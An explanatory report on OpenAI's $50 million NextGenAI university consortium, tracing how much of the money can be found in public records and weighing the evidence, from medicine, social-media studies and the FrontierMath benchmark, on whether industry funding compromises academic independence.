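# OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium and the independence of lab-funded academic research

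## What did OpenAI promise, and what have the universities received?

NextGenAI is a research consortium that OpenAI launched on 4 March 2025 with 15 universities and other institutions, most of them American. OpenAI committed $50 million to it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of a small group of companies, known as labs, that build the most capable AI models. Others include Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Academics study these companies' products, advise governments about them and sometimes find serious faults in them. Academics who take a lab's money may end up judging their own funder, and critics doubt that such research can stay independent.

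### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) names 15 members. Thirteen are universities or university systems: Caltech, California State, Duke, Georgia, Harvard, Howard, MIT, Michigan, Mississippi, Ohio State, Oxford, Sciences Po in Paris and Texas A&M. The other two are Boston Children's Hospital and the Boston Public Library. OpenAI said the consortium would speed up research breakthroughs and transform education, and promised $50 million in research grants, compute funding and API access. It did not say how much would come in each form, how much each member would get, or how many years the commitment would cover.

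The three forms of support differ in how freely universities can use them. A grant is money. Compute is the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. Michigan's compute funding is close to money too, since the university can buy the computing from any provider, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. API access is more restrictive. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's own software send requests to OpenAI's models and receive answers. Researchers normally pay for this, as Jauregui-Volpe explains in *OpenAI Partners with AAU Members and Other Research Institutions*, and API credits work like prepaid use. The model stays on OpenAI's machines, so a researcher with enough credits can send it a million questions but cannot examine its inner workings.

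Company money reaches universities in two legal forms, gifts and sponsored research agreements. A donor may name a broad purpose for a gift, such as digitising old books, but has no contractual claim on the results. A sponsored research agreement is a contract for a defined piece of work, with a plan, a budget and a schedule of reports. It commonly has clauses on who owns inventions and whether the sponsor may see a paper before publication. NextGenAI seems to include elements of both. An Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor, *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?*, described support from OpenAI and Microsoft for a Harvard data project as "unrestricted gifts". Michigan announced an agreement that includes joint research projects with OpenAI, which sounds closer to a sponsored research agreement.

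OpenAI illustrated its plans with nine examples, covering ten of the consortium's members. Nearly all apply AI tools to problems in other fields. Researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital would try to shorten the search for a diagnosis in rare diseases. Oxford's Bodleian Library would transcribe rare texts, Texas A&M would train people in the responsible use of AI, and Howard would develop curricula. The MIT example is closer to research on AI itself, because students and faculty would train and fine-tune their own models. The Harvard and Boston project also aimed to align AI with human values in medical decisions. None of the nine examines the conduct of an AI company, such as its safety practices, its lobbying or the accuracy of its claims. The examples were picked for a launch, so they show what OpenAI wanted to advertise but are a poor sample of what the consortium would go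 on to fund. Michigan and Oxford later invited proposals on the social effects of AI.

### Following the money

John Shaw, Harvard's vice provost for research, told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that OpenAI "approached us to explore strengthening this relationship". OpenAI's money supports the Institutional Data Initiative at the law school, which turns library collections into data sets for AI developers, along with the Harvard Data Science Initiative and projects at the medical school. One grant went to Catherine Brownstein, who looks for the genes behind rare diseases and has worked with an OpenAI engineer on diagnosis. Shaw gave no figure for Harvard's share.

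The University of Mississippi did give a figure in *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research*. NextGenAI would provide $50,000, which a campus research centre would distribute through an internal competition. An equal split of the $50 million would have given each member about $3.3 million.

Michigan's first call for proposals, with a deadline in April 2025, is the most detailed document on how a member would spend the money. A search did not find the university's own page for the call, but Granted AI, a grants directory, has a copy. The university planned to fund five small projects of up to $50,000 and two medium ones of up to $100,000, each lasting 12 months, for a maximum total of $450,000. The directory's summary lists $150,000 per project, but the text of the call contradicts this and is more reliable. The awards include indirect costs, the university's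 charge for buildings and administration, at 56% of direct costs. If that rate applies to the whole budget, a $100,000 award leaves about $64,000 for the research. The money can pay for all kinds of research expenses, including students, as Concentrate reported in *U-M joins new OpenAI initiative to advance AI research and education*. Compute funds and API credits are extra, and the amounts depend on each project's needs.

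Oxford has the largest publicly disclosed single sum. The university and OpenAI agreed on a five-year collaboration that includes a pilot to digitise public domain material, including 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884, and grants for Oxford researchers working on projects with OpenAI, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*. Later in 2025 the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the university, opened a funding call for a £1 million programme on the impact of generative AI. The school and OpenAI each pay £500,000, with API credits and compute funding on top, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford Martin School funding call*.

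Oxford is also a customer of OpenAI. Its AI centre has offered staff discounted licences for ChatGPT Edu, the version of the chatbot for universities, according to the university's *What the OpenAI collaboration means for you*. The university has since extended the product to all staff and students. OpenAI describes NextGenAI as a complement to ChatGPT Edu, so the licences presumably fall outside the $50 million.

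Texas A&M has distributed its NextGenAI support as API credits rather than cash. The Texas A&M Institute of Data Science's *Generative AI Research for Education (GAIRE)* (2025) offers up to ten projects $5,000 each in credits, which they must use within a year and only for work on AI literacy. Grant holders may not use the service with data covered by FERPA, the US law on the privacy of student records. The institute adds up to $2,000 in cash per project. Georgia's arrangement looks similar. The University of Georgia's *UGA awards seed grants to propel interdisciplinary AI research* lists eight grants totalling $276,250, for subjects from depression to poultry management, but the university itself provided that money. NextGenAI added access to OpenAI's models, and the call for that round, the UGA Institute for AI's *Second Interdisciplinary Research Seed Grants Program*, let each project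 request up to $1,000 in credits.

Duke named the projects it selected but published no funding amounts. Deep Tech at Duke, the programme that runs the partnership, chose four projects in metascience, the study of how science works. One team is building a voice-based AI system to help researchers from different fields understand each other, and plans to test it in a randomised trial. Another will train students to spot flawed reasoning in AI output. The partnership was also meant to forecast the economic benefits of using AI in science, according to Duke University's *Duke Partners With OpenAI, Other Universities To Find Best Uses For AI* (2025). Ronnie Chatterji, one of the two professors leading the initiative, was OpenAI's chief economist at the time.

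The library projects give OpenAI material it can use to train AI. Boston Public Library (2025) announced a plan to digitise hundreds of thousands of historical items, partly supported by NextGenAI. OpenAI helps to pay for scanning and project management and has no exclusive rights to the results, according to an NPR story published by KPBS, *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive* (2025). But the company told NPR that it benefits, as others do, from public domain material that AI systems can build on. Old books and government papers make good training data and carry little risk of a copyright suit.

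A further gift from OpenAI came before the library's trustees a year later. Boston Public Library's *APPROVED FA Minutes 3.10.26* (2026) record that the finance committee noted OpenAI would have access to the collections only through the standard public channels, then postponed a decision until the legal documents were ready. Boston Public Library's *BOT Agenda 03.24.26* (2026) lists a motion for the full board to accept $100,000 for digitisation. The motion does not mention NextGenAI, and the agenda does not show whether the trustees passed it.

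### Adding it up

The table lists every amount that has been made public. It treats the Boston gift as part of NextGenAI and converts the Oxford money at $1.35 to the pound.

| Institution | Cash from OpenAI | API credits | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | about $675,000 | amount not public | half of a £1 million programme |
| Michigan | up to $450,000 | amount not public | ceiling in the first call |
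| Boston Public Library | $100,000 | none mentioned | motion before the trustees |
| Mississippi | $50,000 | none mentioned | announced by the university |
| Texas A&M | none mentioned | up to $50,000 | ceiling in the 2025 call |
| Georgia | none mentioned | up to $8,000 | eight projects at the ceiling |
| **Total** | **about $1.28 million** | **up to $58,000** | |

Together these entries come to about $1.3 million, or less than 3% of the $50 million. The true total could be lower, because several entries are ceilings that the actual awards may not have reached. It could also be higher, because nine members do not appear at all, and a search of trustees' minutes and grant databases might well find more. The gap does not show that OpenAI has failed to pay, since universities often keep the size of company gifts private, OpenAI set no public deadline, and the Oxford collaboration runs to 2030.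 Still, most of the commitment cannot be traced through public documents of this kind, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it is cash.

A dollar of credits is worth less to a university than a dollar of cash, which can pay a doctoral student, buy equipment or rent another company's model. Credits can be spent only with OpenAI, which presumably serves them for less than it charges and pays nothing for those left unused. They can still add up to a large headline figure. In July 2026 OpenAI promised $71 million to college students in Georgia, in the form of a $100 credit each for Codex, its AI agent for building software, as Armesto (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges $71 million for Georgia college students to use AI platform*. About 710,000 students would have to use the whole credit to reach that total. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, made a $40 million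 grant for cancer vaccine research at a single centre in North Carolina, which ABC7 Chicago reported in *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). Neither the pledge nor the grant is part of NextGenAI.

### What has come of it so far

OpenAI said at the launch that it looked forward to sharing updates. Searches up to December 2026, 21 months after the launch, found no progress report from the company, no new members, and no list of winners from Michigan or Texas A&M. The first deadline for applicants to Oxford's programme was 19 January 2026, but the searches found no announcement of the chosen project.

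The public results are early or hard to credit to the consortium. Brownstein told the Crimson in March 2025 that her work had produced potential diagnoses for a handful of previously undiagnosed people, which is encouraging but far from a published finding. The Harvard data initiative released nearly a million books to AI researchers in June 2025, but the scans came from an older Google project. The initiative's director hoped to publish results from the Boston documents by the start of 2026, according to Im and Kumar's *How a Harvard Initiative is Translating Archives for AI Models*. Georgia, at least, has continued its seed grants, and it raised the limit on OpenAI credits to $2,000 a project in the 2026 round, according to the UGA Institute for AI's *Third Interdisciplinary Research Seed Grants Program*.

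### The four parts of research independence

The size of a grant is a poor guide to its recipient's independence. Research independence has four parts, and a funder can respect one while limiting another.

Researchers need the freedom to choose their questions. The Texas A&M credits can be spent only on AI literacy, whereas Michigan's call was open to all areas of AI, including its effects on society. Researchers also need to be able to choose their methods and get the data they need. Academics who depend on API credits can test how a model behaves but can't examine how it works, and the company controls their access.

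Independence also includes the freedom to publish any result without waiting for the funder's permission. Duke has said it will make all the findings from its four projects public. The last part is the freedom to criticise the funder by name without risking the next grant. This will be the hardest part for outsiders to check, because a researcher who quietly drops a critical paper leaves no record of it.

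## How short of compute are universities, and does this money help?

The best argument for taking a lab's money is that many academics could not do the research without it. A university may let its staff study any AI model, but they also need chips or model access to run experiments. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes formal academic freedom alongside a "material inability to investigate" the systems that shape public life. If academics refuse the labs' help and find no substitute, most evidence about the strongest models will come from the companies that sell them.

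### The size of the gap

Companies now build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which 87 came from companies, one from a university, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and two from other organisations. The data come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose staff pick the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation. The count is therefore a rough guide to who builds the leading models, and it leaves out a lot of smaller academic work.

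Most academics have very few chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some universities have surely bought more chips since, but the labs' capacity has grown much faster. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later.

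The trend began well before NextGenAI. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson warned in 2023 about industry's growing influence over the field. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues showed that all-academic teams had become rarer at the top conferences. According to *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), this pushed public research towards evaluating and adapting the models that companies release.

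### Federal money is harder to win

American universities have also found it harder to get research money from the government. Total funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that pays for much academic computer science, held steady in the 2025 fiscal year. But the agency made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of successful applications fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. In a survey by the research organisation Ithaka S+R (2026), 8% of respondents reported having a federal grant cancelled in 2025.

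John Brownstein, chief innovation officer at Boston Children's Hospital, welcomed OpenAI's money, telling The Harvard Crimson in March 2025 that funding from new sources was "great to see given some of the constraints in federal funding".

Some universities are shorter of compute than others. In the latest year of data, research spending jumped at the best-funded computing departments but barely changed at the poorer ones. Mississippi is one of the states that get special help from the NSF because they win little research money. Allen and Taufer calculate that the median research university in those states spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. A dollar from OpenAI should therefore help the University of Mississippi more than MIT, but the $50,000 that the university announced is less than 1% of the lower median.

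Tight budgets make the money more useful but also riskier to take. A department with only one willing funder has a strong reason to keep that funder happy, because it has no others to rely on.

### What $50 million would buy

Renting an H100 chip cost $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If OpenAI had paid the whole $50 million in cash and the members had spent all of it on H100s at that price, they could have rented about 17 million chip-hours. That would keep about 1,900 chips running for a year, or about 130 for each of the 15 members.

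The number of H100 chips each member could rent depends on how the rental price is measured. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Each member could rent about 140 chips at the first price or 110 at the second.

None of this would let a university build a leading model. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. At rental prices, the consortium's entire $50 million would cover about 7% of that. Epoch puts the run's cost at $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour, which is less than the rental price, but even at that rate the money would cover only about a tenth of the run.

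The sum is also tiny for OpenAI, which has committed to spending about a thousand times as much, or $50 billion, on compute in 2026. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could provide 17 million chip-hours in about ten hours.

For academics, though, 130 chips would be a big improvement. They would give 32 researchers four chips each, as many as the typical respondent had in the 2024 survey. Renting also lets a team use many chips for a short time. Mississippi's $50,000 would rent about two chips for a year, or 64 chips for 11 days. An experiment that takes 11 days on 64 chips would take nearly six months on four.

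These figures are upper limits, since part of the $50 million comes as research grants and API credits. The researchers also need salaries, and $50,000 would cover only a small part of one.

### What credits and chips each make possible

With API credits, academics can give a model the same symptoms for patients of different races and compare its advice, or measure how often it gives dangerous instructions. A sociologist with only a laptop can run a large study this way. Many leading models are available only through an API. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released that way, making it the most common form of release. But researchers cannot repeat an experiment once the company withdraws the model.

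Chips allow a different kind of research. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with enough chips can download and run these open-weight models. Researchers can record the activity inside the model as it answers, switch off parts of it, or retrain it on altered data to see which faults appear. They can also train small models from scratch. The main weakness of this work is that results from small or open models may not hold for a lab's strongest model.

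Neither credits nor chips give an academic access to a company's unreleased models, training data, records of how people use its products, or internal safety test results. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. An academic with unlimited credits and chips still could not check how thoroughly OpenAI had tested a model before release, or whether an unreleased model behaves worse than the public one. Those checks require the company's permission, whoever pays for the research, and the public descriptions of NextGenAI do not include it.

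Whether universities receive credits or chips may affect which models academics study. Trišović and Sivaloganathan analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models, and identified their funders from the acknowledgments. Papers that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model than otherwise similar papers, and 4.1 points more likely to use one available only through an API. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were slightly more likely to use open models, and more likely to modify a model or build on it.

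The data cannot separate two explanations. The more obvious one is that a chip can run any model a researcher can download, while credits work only on the seller's platform. The other is that researchers who already plan to study ChatGPT are more likely to ask OpenAI for credits. The finding on credits is also fragile, since only 940 papers acknowledged any. When Trišović and Sivaloganathan, who received OpenAI credits themselves, kept only the papers with full data on the authors' countries, the gap in open-weight use shrank to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

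### How much research needs this much compute?

Plenty of useful work needs little compute. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers published in 2024, found more concern about talent and data than about compute, and few differences between academic and industry researchers. The answers are old for this field, and researchers may worry more about compute now. Respondents may also have chosen projects to fit the chips they had, and so would not have reported a shortage.

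Studies of published papers do not settle whether more compute makes research more influential. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and found that those with more compute tended to get more citations. Groups with many chips often also have famous professors and more staff, which may explain the difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from papers at leading conferences on language processing.

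OpenAI accepts that academics can do much of the work without a lab's resources. When it gave money to the Alignment Project, a British government fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, it wrote that in many kinds of inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the subjects the fund supports, but says that labs are in a unique position to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute. This seems about right, since a mathematician can prove results about what an overseer can verify without much compute, but studying how dangerous behaviour changes as models grow takes thousands of chips.

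Much of the research that a lab might find uncomfortable is also cheap. A political scientist can study lobbying records, and a lawyer can compare a company's safety promises with its conduct, without renting any chips. A university gives up very little by refusing lab money for this kind of work.

The shortage of compute is also a poor explanation for much of what NextGenAI is publicly known to have funded. Boston Public Library, for example, needed scanners and people to run them. The shortage better explains the funding for MIT's model-training project.

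### Could universities go elsewhere?

The main public alternative in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre, which is now working out how a permanent version will run. A team that wins enough time on a public machine can study open-weight models without help from a lab.

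Many teams will not win enough compute. NAIRR still lacks permanent authorisation from Congress, and Trişović and Sivaloganathan point out that part of what it hands out is company credits. From 2014 to 2023, about 71% of users of the older national computing resources worked at the most research-intensive universities. Most of NextGenAI's American universities are in that group, so they are better placed than most to do without OpenAI.

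Academics can apply for time on Britain's public AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. In June 2026 the government announced £60 million (about $81 million) over six years for two university research labs, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*. That is more than OpenAI promised to all 15 NextGenAI members. Oxford will host one lab and take part in the other, which University College London leads. The Oxford lab will look for ways to train AI with less computing power, and the London lab will develop tools that run on widely available hardware.

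If this works, academics will need the companies' chips less. But it will take years, and new training methods do not help anyone examine the models that companies sell today. The Oxford lab is also looking for partners across the AI industry to add to the government's funding.

The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, is far larger than NextGenAI but offers much less independence. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to its consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion and AMD, another chip maker, $500 million. OpenAI promised $200 million, four times its commitment to NextGenAI, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

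A professor who uses OpenAI credits through Genesis, a government programme, still relies on OpenAI. Large teams applying for the programme's $293 million in research funding also needed a private-sector partner. That partner could be a company that builds no AI models, but a university that refused all company partners could not have led or joined a large team.

Public computers cannot replace API access, because closed models run only on computers that the developer controls, but universities can pay for that access themselves. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) reports that the NSF and the Department of Energy have begun to arrange for researchers to buy API services through their grants. Many research budgets could cover credits of the size offered at Georgia and Texas A&M. Researchers who pay for their own access are not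 indebted to OpenAI, although the company can still close their accounts.

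## Does company money change what academics study, find or say?

Company money can influence research in four ways. A company can fund some topics and not others. The studies it pays for can lean towards results that favour it. Its contracts can let it block or delay papers. Researchers can also keep quiet about its faults to keep their access or win the next grant. Biased results have been measured many times in medicine. There is some evidence about the choice of topics in technology research, and very little about self-censorship.

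### Influence without pressure

A funder can change what academics study without putting pressure on anyone. Suppose 20 projects reach the final round of a competition that has money for seven, and five of the 20 are critical of the funder. If a lottery picked the winners, an average of 1.75 critical projects would win (7 × 5/20). Suppose instead that the funder removes four of the five critical projects before the lottery. Only one of the remaining 16 is critical, so the average falls to 0.44 (7 × 1/16). The chance that no critical project wins rises from about 8% to 56%.

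These invented numbers illustrate a selection effect. It can occur even if all seven winners are honest, choose their own methods and publish whatever they find. The funder might drop the four projects without meaning to avoid criticism, perhaps because they have little to do with its products or because its staff know the other applicants better. This could happen at Michigan, which chooses its NextGenAI projects jointly with OpenAI, but outsiders would have to see the rejected proposals to find out.

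### The evidence from medicine

The best measurements come from medicine, where thousands of trials test whether a product works and most reports name the funder. The fullest account is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues wrote in 2017 for Cochrane, a nonprofit that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

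Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, a pattern known as the funding effect. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

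The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from something these checks miss. For example, a company might test its drug against a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the gap may reflect companies' choice of drugs rather than bias, since they have a good idea of which drugs are promising before they pay for a trial.

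More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders.

Sponsors often control the data as well. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, studied 69 company-sponsored trials from The Lancet and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contract research firm. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, report that contracts limiting what academic authors can do are also common.

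The medical evidence applies best to AI studies that grade a lab's models or measure the harm they do. A drug trial tests the sponsor's own product, and a lot of money depends on the result. Most of the known NextGenAI projects use OpenAI's models to study something else, such as the causes of rare diseases, and OpenAI has little reason to care which gene is responsible.

### How many AI academics have taken company money?

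Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, used public CVs and websites to check whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including OpenAI. They found enough information on 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had taken company money. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 had taken such money, and the number rose to 32 when they also counted PhD funding and past jobs, including internships. Of the 17 position papers they found on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had an author with a financial tie.

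The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit friendly scientists. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, cigarette companies promised to support research into smoking and health. By 1986 the council they set up had spent more than $130 million. It funded a good deal of useful science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the grants, often lawyers, refused to fund proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. The finalists example works the same way.

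Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies can gain similar benefits from their grants, such as a better public image and a supply of sympathetic experts. However, the evidence of intent is much weaker than it is for the tobacco companies. Lawsuits forced those companies to hand over internal documents, and nothing similar has happened with technology companies' grants. Reuters obtained documents in which Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were Google's own employees. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they cannot prove intent, and that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

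The main objection is that a financial tie does not prove bias. A professor who spent one summer at Google as a student counts as having a tie for life, and the study did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. The study also gives no evidence that companies singled out ethicists. Among all AI professors with known funding, 58% (48 of 83) had taken company money, the same share as among those who wrote on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that companies also fund plenty of useful research.

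### Topics, citations and hidden ties

Comparing papers by their funding is a better test of company influence than counting grants. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgments to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those that named no funder. The gap may exist because companies are good at picking strong researchers, or their money and equipment may improve the work.

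The differences in topics were small. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the references in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in those with no funding. Papers with public or nonprofit funding leaned more towards theory. Gnewuch and Ruas describe company-funded research as insular because it cites other company-funded papers more than the rest of the field does, but papers in the other two groups had an even stronger bias towards citing their own group. They did not examine whether the findings suited the funder.

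Research on social media shows a clearer skew. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for recent funding, jobs or joint work connecting the authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Some of these ties consisted only of writing a paper with a company employee, which many academics would not consider a conflict.

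The true share is probably higher than public records show. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Editors with company ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, so researchers favoured by companies also help to judge independent work.

Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and especially rare in research on platform dynamics. Studies of careless users are presumably less damaging to a platform company than studies of its design. The data cannot show whether the companies changed researchers' interests or backed people whose interests already suited them, but in either case the public gets less research on the platforms.

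### Meta and the 2020 election

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, 2025) points out that technology companies control much of the data and funding that researchers need. Their control of data matters even when academics refuse their money, as a project on the 2020 US election shows.

Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other members of the team. Meta covered the costs of the research but paid the academics nothing. Tucker told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". Still, many of the academics had earlier or separate links to the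 company. In the disclosures for one paper, Gentzkow, Freelon and colleagues list research grants from Meta to seven of the academics, including both leaders.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the project's independent observer, attended more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said the academics made the final decisions about the design of the studies, the analysis and the text. But they could not get the raw data on individual users, and Meta would not let them invent new features to test. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a form of network data.

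Meta's researchers also suggested first finishing the papers they thought least likely to find large effects, perhaps only because these were the quickest to write. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for others. By contrast, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having had full independence throughout.

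The first four papers came out in July 2023. Changing what people saw in their feeds for three months did not reduce political polarisation, though three months around an election is a short time to change anyone's politics. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to evidence that the platforms' main features do not on their own cause harmful polarisation. The journal Science objected to this reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Some of the academics also disagreed with Meta in public, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*.

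A more serious dispute followed in 2024 over one of the four papers, which had found 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources in Facebook's normal feed than in a feed that showed the newest posts first. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% over an overlapping period.

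The paper may therefore have made Facebook's usual algorithm look better than it was. The 24% cannot simply be subtracted from the 40.9%, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and their dates do not match exactly. According to the ADM+S Centre, Meta said it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. This could happen without anyone pressuring the academics, because Meta controlled the product they were measuring.

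Two members of the project, González-Bailón and Lazer, have since defended it in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025). They agreed that companies have too much power over data, but rejected the charge that the academics had let Meta control how they coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that other researchers cannot properly replicate work that relies on a company's own classifiers.

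In another paper from the project, published in July 2026, researchers removed posts by untrustworthy sources from some users' feeds for three months and found no change in ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, called the study good science in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But he noted that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it twice, and that 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees.

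Through the project, Meta also paid for research suggesting that people feel better without its products, and the academics published it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) compared people who left one of the platforms for the six weeks before the election with people who left for only one week. Those who left for six weeks scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These effects are small, and the Facebook one would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

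### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI's contract kept its funding of the FrontierMath benchmark secret at first. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch made the funding public by updating its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

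Many of the 60 or more mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know either. One of Epoch's contractors complained about this on the online forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and the contractor believed most of them expected only Epoch to have the answers.

OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch was still completing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

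Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing its funder until around the launch of o3. Epoch later gave a slightly different account, saying that it needed permission to announce OpenAI's role publicly but could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. It had not answered a question about this when Fortune (2025) covered the dispute. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the o3 score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. The contractor offered no evidence that the score was false. But commenters on the post pointed out that OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could use the problems to compare versions of a model during development, even without training on them.

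Epoch is a research institute, not a university. OpenAI left it free to publish any model's score, but the contract restricted disclosure of the funding. That restriction still matters for research independence, because people trusted FrontierMath more when they thought no AI company was involved.

### Do funded academics hold back?

There is much less evidence that academics stay silent to protect their funding. Abdalla and Abdalla point to the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry. They say it has been largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause, but admit the funding may not be the reason.

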